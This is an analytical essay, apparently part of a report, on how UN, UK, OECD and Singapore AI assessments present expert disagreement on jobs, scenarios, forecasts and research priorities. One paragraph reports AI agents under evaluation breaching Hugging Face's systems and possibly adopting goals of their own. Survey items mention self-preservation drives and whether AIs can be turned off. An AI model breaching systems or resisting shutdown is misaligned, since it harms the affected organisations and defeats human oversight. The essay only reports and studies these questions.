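Separate documents are useful only if the chairs also keep their roles apart when they speak. In the press release, which identifies her as Co-Chair, Ressa describes the risks to "our species" as too high. At the press conference, she said it was "me speaking not as a panel chair" when she made one remark, about taking the facts to the public if governments fail to act. Listeners could reasonably conclude that she said everything else on the panel's behalf, including her description of the report as "the minimum we all agree on", which goes further than the panel's disclaimer. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than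 science and regulation* (2026) reports her saying that a finding needed broad scientific consensus, which is compatible with the disclaimer.

In explaining why economists disagree about AI, Bengio contradicted the report he was presenting. He told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". The panel writes in its footnote on the survey by Karger and colleagues that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". Bengio's explanation is closer to the passage on jobs in his other report, the 2026 safety report. Bengio and the panel may each be right about different economists.

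Ordinary members had nothing comparable at the launch. The press release offers them for interviews and adds that over 30 would be in Geneva the following week. A member can disagree publicly in an interview, but only if a journalist asks about the disagreement, and people who download the report won't see the answer. At the press conference, Ressa mentioned one member, an economist from Singapore who had gone through much of the material with the chairs, but she didn't say what he had concluded. He is evidently Leslie Teo, though the transcript has "Leslie Cho".

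The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) includes comments from Bengio and an ordinary panel member, Qinghua Lu. Published on 21 September, it announced the panel's first thematic brief, on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio says the incident raises serious questions about how developers train agents. Lu, an expert in AI engineering, points to methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity that people could adapt, but warns that these may not be enough. They emphasize different things, but their views are compatible.

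The release also gives two interpretations of the incident without attributing either to anyone. One is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel calls the graver concern, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both could be true, and some members may give far more weight to one of them. Quotations in a press release are a poor way to learn members' views, because whoever writes the release chooses whom to quote. The panel could instead let any member publish a signed 200-word comment next to the chairs' message. Seoighe had roughly this opportunity in Bengio's 2024 interim report.

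### Two employment studies

In section 2.3 of its July report, the United Nations panel compares two studies of AI and jobs. One found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The other, which used Danish data, found effects near zero on employment, hours or wages. The panel calls this difference "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments".

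The references lead to papers by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen on the US and by Humlum and Vestergaard on Denmark, both in their 2025 versions. The studies differ in much more than the country:

| | US study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Aged 22 to 25 in the headline result | Workers in 11 exposed occupations, not only the young |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations against less exposed ones | Workers and workplaces that took up chatbots against those that did not |
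| Data | Payroll records from late 2022 into 2025 | Surveys in late 2023 and 2024, linked to official records |
| Result | Relative decline of roughly 15% | Near zero |

Age alone could explain a large part of the gap. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the people in an exposed occupation, and that their employment falls by 15% while nobody else's changes. Total employment in the occupation then falls by 0.08 × 15% = 1.2%. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out only average effects larger than one or two per cent, so they might not have detected a loss of this size.

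The US figure is also a relative decline. If young people's employment falls from 100 to 95 in exposed occupations and rises from 100 to 112 in other occupations, the relative decline is 15% (95 / 112 = 0.85), although their employment in exposed occupations has fallen by only 5%.

The methods would give different answers even in the same country. If every employer in an industry hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to do junior work, the US method, which compares exposed and less exposed occupations, would show the decline. Comparing workplaces that promote chatbots with those that don't would show no difference, because both kinds had cut back. But researchers using the US method may also attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hit exposed occupations harder, such as the rise in interest rates that slowed hiring at software companies around the time ChatGPT appeared.

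The US data also cover a later period, when AI systems were more capable and more firms used them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published an update in August 2026, after the panel's report, under a title that begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They now put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. If this figure is comparable with the earlier one, the gap has widened, and a study that ended in 2024 would have missed part of it. The title also suggests that the US researchers, like the Danish ones, see no large effect on the workforce as a whole. The two results may therefore not conflict.

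Institutions could still matter, but the panel doesn't specify which ones. Strict job protection, the obvious guess, is an unlikely reason for the near-zero result, because Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards and the state supports people while they look for new work. To test the panel's explanation, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same age group and years in both countries. Any remaining gap would be much better evidence about institutions.

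The panel is more cautious in section 4.1, where it writes that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about labour-market effects. That is hard to reconcile with section 2.3, where the panel draws a conclusion about why two studies differ. Readers can find this problem themselves only because the panel gave a reference for each result, rather than writing that some studies find job losses and others do not.

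### Opposing groups that explain themselves

Attribution is most useful when it comes with reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk with 22 participants. The concerned group consisted of experts on the subject, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

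Neither group moved much towards the other's view, even after weeks of reading and discussing the arguments. They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

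The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of severe harms from AI, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon a disaster could happen and how complete it would be. An official who knew only the figures for 2100 would probably assume that the sceptics consider AI harmless.

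These results answer four of the five questions unusually well, but they don't answer the second, which is how many experts hold each view. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of each group doesn't indicate how common its view is in the field. The groups also differ in profession, so it is hard to tell whether the sceptics doubt the danger because of particular arguments or because generalist forecasters distrust dramatic predictions.

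Field's survey has a broader sample and less explanation. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean answers for six of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
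| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups nearly agree that advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differ widely on whether people could turn such systems off. This difference is more informative than dividing experts into worried and unworried, because it identifies a premise that engineers can at least partly test. All three groups lean towards saying that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although academics and industry staff also lean slightly towards calling those risks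 overstated.

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence for two camps is modest, because he links two beliefs when their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. He also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety, and suggests that better explanations of basic concepts would help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry could explain their knowledge.

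The column for safety researchers needs particular caution. They made up 9.3% of respondents, about ten of 111. All nine of their published means match a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated. A reader who saw only "safety researchers disagree with academics" would not know how small the first group was.

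### Mapping the arguments of named speakers

A third method uses what experts have already said in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several large language models to break the arguments in Lex Fridman podcast interviews into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and evaluations. They then compared guests who had reached opposite conclusions, whether or not the guests had ever met.

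One comparison gives the reasoning of LeCun and Yampolskiy, whom Field used as extremes. LeCun argues that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superintelligent system would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

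In the comparison between Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, the two agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help, which evidence could settle. They also disagree about whether the transition is worth the loss of stability, a dispute over values that evidence could not settle.

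Koçak and colleagues also checked whether opposite conclusions really conflict, by asking whether one speaker could hold both. They found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk were incompatible, compared with 37% of the 2,358 pairs about employment. An assessment that lists "optimists" and "pessimists" about jobs may therefore present many compatible claims as if they conflicted.

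The method could misrepresent the people it names, because the arguments for 76% of the conclusions included at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. For example, the models attribute to Yampolskiy the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which he would probably accept. But speakers left evaluations unstated more often than any other type of premise (42.5% of evaluations), so the models had to guess most often about people's values, where a wrong guess is likely to cause the most offence. Podcast guests are also not a representative sample, and the researchers counted conclusions rather than people. An assessment panel could avoid the guessing by sending each expert a draft of the paragraph about them.

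### Named votes

The Bank of England has long published both who supported its interest rate decisions and the reasons for them. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee vote on the rate, and the Bank publishes each member's vote with the decision. Since November 2025, the minutes have also included a short statement by each member. Because the Bank releases transcripts of the meetings only after eight years, members can speak fairly freely, but the published votes mean they cannot hide their final position.

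The vote of August 2025 shows how a final count can hide members' positions. Four members wanted to leave the rate at 4.25%, four wanted to cut it to 4%, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it to 3.75%. With no majority, the committee voted again, and Taylor joined those who preferred 4%, making the final count five to four. The Bank published both rounds, but anyone who knew only the final count would have placed Taylor in the middle of the committee, when he had wanted the largest cut.

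The UN panel couldn't copy this procedure exactly. A committee that sets interest rates has to choose one number several times a year, while the panel makes hundreds of statements and can leave out any that cause trouble. If 40 members voted on 50 findings, the 2,000 votes would fit in a spreadsheet, but nobody would read 2,000 explanations. The panel could limit the vote to the findings in its executive summary and ask for reasons only from members who reject one. The Bank's committee members also joined knowing that their votes would be public, but the UN panel's current members did not. It would be fair to introduce named votes when the next panel is appointed and use anonymous counts until then.

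## Competing scenarios set side by side

A scenario describes a possible future that nobody has to believe in, unlike a published vote, which shows what each member of a committee believes. When a document sets several scenarios side by side, readers can easily mistake them for the positions of rival groups of experts.

### Scenarios, forecasts and positions

A scenario might include the sentence "By 2030, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks." The writer is only asking readers to suppose that this happens. A forecaster would also say how likely it is, and the sentence would be a position only if someone held that view.

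One expert can find several scenarios plausible. An economist who gives three of them probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15% doesn't belong to any camp. A set can also include a scenario that no expert believes. The five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, and the centre chose them partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking. A far-fetched scenario may be worth including because it tests a policy most severely.

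Authors can also stop expecting a scenario they once found likely. *AI 2027* describes a path from current AI to systems that improve themselves. Its authors have since moved their median estimates later, towards 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), so citing the scenario as their current forecast misreports their views.

The same review summarises a dispute over such detailed stories. Proponents say that spelling out the intermediate steps forces critics to identify the one they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Both points are sound. A critic who rejects step four has explained why he disagrees, whereas a statement that "some experts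 are sceptical" gives no reason. But a reader who finds every step believable may greatly overestimate the chance of the ending.

### Three sets of futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office made in 2023 with over 70 experts. For the 2023 set, the office picked five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent and kept a shortlist of 13. The experts then chose five by voting for those they judged "most diverse and informative". These could include scenarios they thought very unlikely, so the vote doesn't show which futures they expected.

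The 2026 update has six uncertainties, because the office now separates the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it. It scores each on a scale from 1 to 5 and groups its five scenarios by how capable AI becomes:

- AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks (Slow Burn and Open Frontier).
- AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy).
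- AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Take-Off).

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2, largely because many more people have access to powerful models in Open Frontier. Two experts could therefore agree about the technology and still expect very different amounts of harm, though the scenarios are not evidence that any experts do.

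The office added Augmented Growth, in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a good reason to include a scenario in a planning exercise, but readers can't infer from it how many experts expect a boom. The five scenarios also leave out the view, which some people hold, that progress will stop soon. Even a capability score of 1 means that AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026.

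In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios. According to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, these range from stalled to accelerated progress, and the work contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. In that report, Bengio and colleagues describe three possible courses up to 2030, in which AI progress slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically.

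| Set | Number | What separates the futures | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | 5 | Capability, access, safety, use, geopolitics | Presented as "not predictions" |
| UK, 2026 | 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs, global cooperation | Declared out of scope |
| OECD, 2026 | 4 | Pace of AI progress | None in the abstract |
| Safety report, 2026 | 3 | Pace of AI progress | None in the statement of the three courses |

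Bengio's 2024 interim report attributed expectations of a slowdown and of very rapid progress to different experts. The 2026 statement describes three possible futures without attributing them to anyone, so readers could conclude that all the experts consider all three about equally plausible.

Readers who are given no probabilities may infer them from the number of scenarios. Two of the five UK scenarios have slow progress and one has a take-off, so readers might assign these outcomes probabilities of 40% and 20%. If the office had written three versions of Take-Off, the second figure would have risen to three in seven, or 43%, without any change in expert opinion.

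The office also judges likelihood elsewhere in the report. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". In the Open Frontier scenario, by contrast, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and access gets the maximum score of 5. The office therefore seems to consider this scenario less likely than some of the others, but readers have to compare two distant pages to infer this.

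### The UN panel's single path

In section 3.1 of its July report, the United Nations panel has a passage on "possible future artificial intelligence trajectories". Despite the plural, it describes only one:

- In the short term, models get larger, reasoning models become mainstream, and early agents handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, AI progresses towards causal reasoning, networks of agents work together, and AI combines with robotics.
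- In the long term, agents organise and improve themselves, and the technology accelerates exponentially.

The panel mentions that a shortage of energy and high-quality data hampers steady progress, but doesn't describe a future in which the shortage halts it. An expert who expects a plateau would have to reject the last stage, and readers would not learn from the panel that such experts exist.

The stages also have no dates. One member could expect self-improving agents by 2030 and another by 2080, and both could accept the text. Readers therefore can't tell from the passage whether members disagree about speed. For officials, this may be the most important kind of disagreement, because they would need a different plan if they had four years to prepare than if they had fifty.

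The medium-term stage also includes mature tools for understanding how AI systems work and "established governance frameworks". At the start of section 3.1, however, the panel warns that governance is not keeping pace. Both could be true if governments catch up, but that is as much a hope as a forecast. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, an arms race leads developers to neglect safety while capabilities surge. If the panel had described separate paths, its readers could have considered fast technical progress both with and without good governance.

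The panel could have done this in very little space, since the safety report's statement of the three courses takes only one sentence.

### Asking the same experts about three futures

Surveys can combine scenarios with forecasts by asking each expert what would happen in every scenario. The UN panel cites such a survey in its section on the economy, the one by Karger and colleagues on the US economy. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. The examples included freelance software work:

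- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all jobs that would take five days.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, as well as most people at most other cognitive and physical tasks.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, since regulation or social norms might delay its use. They gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast economic outcomes under each one and also "unconditionally", taking all the possibilities into account.

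The economists' answers show what a document could print next to a set of scenarios:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Middle half of economists | 16.8–60.0% | 31.5–64.5% | 6.7–20.0% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity by 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

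The last three rows give medians. Every economist appears in every column, so the columns do not represent opposing groups. Only the second row records disagreement about the pace of AI. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The UN panel reports two figures from this survey: AI will add about 1.2% a year to productivity by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. The same people gave both figures, and the 1.2% already accounts for the chance of rapid progress, so the two are not rival forecasts.

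The range of 1.9–2.0% covers the medians of four groups: 2.0% for economists, superforecasters and the general public, and 1.9% for AI experts. The panel's footnote attributes the range to the median economist, but a median is a single number. The narrow range does not show that individuals nearly agreed, because it does not measure how far apart they were.

As explained earlier, the panel mistook productivity growth from all causes for AI's contribution, which was closer to 0.2 percentage points a year in the median forecast. The mistake also makes the scenario seem to matter less than it does. Subtracting the 0.97% that Karger and colleagues give for 2025 from the economists' forecast for rapid progress leaves about 1.0 point. By this rough measure, AI's contribution under rapid progress is more than four times as large as in the median forecast, whereas the panel's figures suggest that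 it is less than twice as large. For comparison, the information technology boom arguably added 0.65 points in the late 1990s.

### What two averages hide

In its footnote on the survey, the panel adds that the vast majority of expert disagreement lies within scenarios and not between them. A small invented example shows what this means. Three experts forecast annual productivity growth, in per cent, for a slow and a fast scenario:

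| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Expert 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expert 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If both scenarios are equally likely, all six forecasts count equally. Their overall mean is 1.4, and they lie 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 away from it. The squares of these distances add up to 2.4, so the total variance is 2.4 / 6 = 0.40.

Within the slow scenario, the forecasts differ from their average by 0.6, 0 and 0.6 percentage points, so the variance is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.24. The variance within the fast scenario is also 0.24. The two scenario averages each differ from the overall mean by 0.4, so the variance between scenarios is 0.4² = 0.16. A report that printed only "1.0% if AI progress is slow, 1.8% if it is fast" would leave out the disagreement within each scenario, which is 0.24 of the total variance of 0.40, or 60%. Readers would probably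 assume that experts are mainly unsure about the pace of AI.

The share of the variance that the averages leave out depends on how likely the scenarios are. If the fast one has a probability of 14%, the variance between scenarios falls to 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.8² = 0.077, while the variance within them stays at 0.24, so the two averages leave out 76% of the total. Readers can't work out this share if a document doesn't give probabilities.

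Readers also need to know which expert gave which probability, because the same table of conditional forecasts can produce different gaps between the experts' overall forecasts. If all three experts give each scenario 50%, their overall forecasts are 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, a gap of 1.2 points between the lowest and highest. If expert 1 is sure that progress will be slow and expert 3 is sure that it will be fast, their overall forecasts are 0.4 and 2.4, and the gap grows to 2.0. If each is sure of the opposite, their forecasts are 1.2 and 1.6, and the gap shrinks to 0.4.

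### Disagreement and uncertainty within a scenario

The example treats each forecast as a single number, but experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Suppose this uncertainty adds 0.60 to the variance. The total is then 1.00, and 84% of it lies within scenarios. Only 24 of those 84 percentage points come from disagreement between the experts, and the other 60 would remain even if all three gave identical answers.

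This distinction matters for the real survey too. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a blog post, quotes the researchers as saying that "only 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios", which they attribute to disagreement about AI capabilities. The figure is for the economists' forecasts of GDP growth by 2030. Karger and colleagues also separate the uncertainty of individual forecasters from the disagreement between them:

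| Share of variance | Economists, GDP growth 2030 | Economists, labour force participation 2050 | AI experts, labour force participation 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios: forecasters' own uncertainty | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Within scenarios: disagreement between forecasters | 16.1% | 39.6% | 61.7% |
| Between scenarios | 5.2% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

For GDP growth, nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. The typical economist doesn't know how fast the economy will grow, even if she is told how capable AI will be. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement among the AI experts accounts for more than half of the variance. A summary that described both as "disagreement within scenarios" would mislead a funder about where a discussion between experts might help.

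The variance between scenarios includes each forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will occur, and little of it is disagreement. For economists and AI experts combined, 5.4% of the variance in forecasts of GDP growth lies between scenarios, but only 0.4 percentage points of this come from differences in the probabilities they gave each scenario. The UN panel's footnote is therefore right that experts disagree mostly within scenarios, but disagreement of any kind makes up only about a sixth of the variance in these forecasts.

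The panel also wrongly attached the finding to the estimates of productivity growth. The survey asked for only a single best estimate of productivity growth, without the low and high estimates that the calculation needs. The finding covers GDP, labour force participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality. It may well hold for productivity too, but the survey can't show this.

The 5.2% figure may also understate how much the pace of AI matters. Participants gave low and high estimates only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast, so the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, and any difference between those two counts as variance within a scenario. For 11–21% of the economists, depending on the question, the answers also implied an impossible distribution for the combined scenario. This happens when someone gives rapid progress a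 high probability but keeps a narrow unconditional forecast. Dropping such answers may remove some of the economists for whom the scenario matters most.

The scenarios were also broad. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes a caveat that two respondents who chose the rapid scenario may have had different capabilities in mind. If one imagined AI that can run a laboratory and the other imagined AI that can also run a factory, their different growth forecasts would count as a dispute about economics, even though the respondents were assuming different AI capabilities.

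The finding contradicts Cunningham's 2025 claim, quoted by Karger and colleagues, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Both could be true of different groups. In public debate, people who expect very little from AI argue with people who expect it to replace nearly all labour, so they disagree widely about the technology itself. The economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14%, and few were near certain of it. In a group like that, differing expectations about the pace of AI can't explain much of the disagreement.

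### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science argues that scenarios are for "deep uncertainty", in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't resolve it. The office intends its five scenarios for testing policies. If a plan works in all of them, an official can adopt it without knowing which is most likely. Probabilities might do harm, because a department that sees 14% next to a scenario may ignore that scenario.

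Assigning probabilities to the scenarios is also technically difficult. The office says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each and could pass from one into another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing, which makes them useful for testing a policy but not quite forecasts. Six uncertainties with five levels each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any exact combination is very unlikely.

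These are good reasons not to put a number on a whole narrative, but weaker reasons not to put one on each of the three levels of capability behind the narratives. Karger and colleagues dealt with the overlap by asking which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match to AI in 2030, so the three probabilities had to add up to 100%. The drawback is the vagueness described in the blog's quotation, and answers about a panel's future verdict are easy to misreport, as the Forecasting Research Institute found.

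Officials need probabilities when a plan works in some futures and wastes money in others. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only if AI takes off. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of a take-off is above 5%. An official can learn from the scenario what the safeguard is for, but not whether to buy it. Without an estimate from experts, she will use her own guess or give up on the question.

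The spread of the experts' probabilities would help her as much as the average. In the survey, at least three-quarters of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or more. If rapid progress in the survey's sense were the event she feared, she could buy the safeguard without settling their disagreement. If it cost £3 billion, the threshold would be 15%, and the disagreement would matter a great deal: the median economist, at 10%, would advise against it, while at least a quarter would advise her to go ahead. (The survey's rapid scenario is not the same as Take-Off, since it includes robots that can help in any home or factory, so she couldn't simply transfer the numbers.)

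The best argument against publishing such figures is that they are unstable. In February 2026, the institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its monthly panel. The median economist there gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the figure in the original survey, and the slow scenario 25%, compared with about 40% in the original. The two samples differed, and some of the original answers were four months old, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from economists changing their minds.

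The forecasts for what would happen in a given scenario differed much less. If AI progress was rapid, the median economist in the original survey expected annual GDP growth of 3.3% by 2030, and the median economist on the panel expected 3.0%. An annual assessment could therefore print the forecasts for each scenario, with their spread, and update the scenarios' probabilities more often. The UN panel could use its thematic briefs for these updates, printing its 40 members' probabilities for each scenario.

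## Disagreement in lists of research priorities

People who disagree sharply about AI can agree on a list of research priorities more easily than on an assessment, because a research funder often does not need to know how likely a danger is. An official deciding whether to buy a £1 billion safeguard does need to know, but studying a danger usually costs far less than preventing it. As a result, readers can learn less about contributors' beliefs from a list of research priorities than from an assessment.

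### How opponents can sign the same list

Suppose two experts consider a $10 million project that would cut the risk of loss of control by 1% of its current level. Both put the damage from such an event at $1 trillion. The first expert thinks the chance of it happening is 10%, so she values the project at 0.10 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. The second thinks the chance is 0.2% and values the project at $20 million. Both value another $10 million project, on AI-assisted fraud, at $100 million.

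| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss of control | 10% | 0.2% |
| Value of the project on loss of control | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Value of the project on fraud | $100 million | $100 million |
| Choice if there is money for only one | Loss of control | Fraud |

The two experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 50, yet both think each project is worth more than it costs, and both would sign a list that included the two projects. Their disagreement shows only when somebody asks them to rank the projects or sets a budget. The second expert would call the project on loss of control a waste of money only if she put the risk below 0.1%. Even then she might not object to listing it, because adding an item to a list takes no money away from the others.

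A list of priorities can also hide disagreement by leaving out contested proposals. Suppose 100 experts consider two proposals. All 100 find the first mildly useful. Thirty think the second should be the field's top priority, and seventy think it is a dead end. A list of points of broad consensus will include only the first, and its readers won't learn that the second existed.

A committee that wants to keep everyone's support may include a proposal that only some participants favor. In the 2025 Singapore list, Song and colleagues write that they tried to include the topics researchers suggested. An item's presence could therefore mean that nearly everyone supports it, or that a few people asked for it and nobody objected.

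### How the Singapore lists came about

The committee behind the 2025 list wrote a consultation draft that combined proposals from the 2025 International AI Safety Report with those in other recent attempts to set priorities. Song and colleagues name 13 of these attempts, including some from AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and some from government bodies in the UK and the US. All the participants received the draft and commented on it in writing and in person, over several rounds. The list came out on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the conference.

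This procedure probably favoured topics already in the draft, because they would stay unless someone argued for removing them, while a missing topic needed someone to argue for adding it. The short time between the conference and publication left little opportunity for either.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues revised the 2025 list in the same way. The committee and the participants commented on drafts before and after a meeting on 18 and 19 May, and the new list came out in July. The 2025 list has three broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 list adds a fourth, society's resilience to misuse and accidents, which had been part of the third. Bengio and colleagues explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

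Neither edition ranks its research areas or gives ratings or votes. The 2026 edition comes closer to setting priorities, with a new section that sorts research directions into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and open-weight models. For each area, it lists the directions that "experts judge most urgent", but it does not specify which experts made these judgements, or how. The section lists about 35 directions in no stated order, so it gives little help to a funder who can afford only five.

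### Where the lists admit disagreement

The 2025 list clearly states a dispute between experts in only one place, the section on assessing the risk of loss of control. There, Song and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control scenarios". They quote the 2025 safety report, which describes three views: that loss of control within the next several years is implausible, that it is likely, and that its likelihood is modest but its severity justifies attention. They conclude that this disagreement shows a need for better ways to assess the risk.

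This sensible response turns a disagreement into a research topic that all three groups can support, and it gives readers the competing views. But the only example after the quotation is a public statement by company heads and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Readers get no comparable example of the view that loss of control is implausible, and no reasons for any of the three views.

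The corresponding section of the 2026 list no longer mentions the dispute. Bengio and colleagues write that assessing the risk is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", which describes uncertainty that everyone might share. They also report "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon become something like an invasive species in cyberspace, but don't mention any scientists who find these fears exaggerated. The experts had not settled their differences, since the safety report published earlier in 2026 still describes some of them as considering loss of control implausible.

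In the conclusion of the 2026 list, Bengio and colleagues make a new kind of admission: "Not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize the research objectives outlined here." This is more informative than a general disclaimer because it identifies what the contributors disagree about, but it gives no example of two objectives that they would rank differently. The executive summary mentions only a "high level of expert agreement on research priorities", so people who read only the summary will get a different impression.

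Some doubts also appear in the short boxes that open most sections and describe recent developments, advantages and challenges. One example concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that its techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition", but in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much unique, practical value the techniques offer. Readers can't tell whether the field as a whole has become less confident or whether sceptics had more influence on the second text.

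The label "open question" raises the same problem as "no consensus", since it covers both shared ignorance and firm dispute. The 2026 list's companion report on AI agents closes with a section on open questions, and according to the executive summary, the evidence is less mature for systems of several interacting agents than for some other topics. A funder might respond to shared ignorance with exploratory work, and to a firm dispute with an experiment that both sides have agreed on in advance. Such an experiment could address a question from the 2026 list, whether new interpretability techniques have practical advantages over simpler ones. Researchers on both sides could choose a task, predict which technique will do better, and publish their predictions before the test.

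### What changed between the editions

The 2025 list covers two topics that have no entry in the main report of 2026. It has an entry on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that allows authorised people to correct its goals or shut it down. It also has a section on "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to test whether safety methods can detect it. Song and colleagues called work on model organisms important and cited a survey that found it underrepresented.

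Bengio and colleagues explain what they added but not what they removed. They may have wanted a shorter text, or thought other entries were close enough to the two topics they dropped. For example, one of the companion report's ten principles is that people should be able to interrupt an agent. Some participants may also have argued that the two topics were unpromising, in which case the list omits a disagreement that a funder would want to know about.

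The contributors also changed between editions. Judging by the names, only about a third of the 2026 contributors had contributed in 2025. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the early work on corrigibility took place, contributed in 2025, but nobody from the institute is listed in 2026. This may be a coincidence. Still, because the two groups differ, readers can't treat a difference between the editions as a change in expert opinion.

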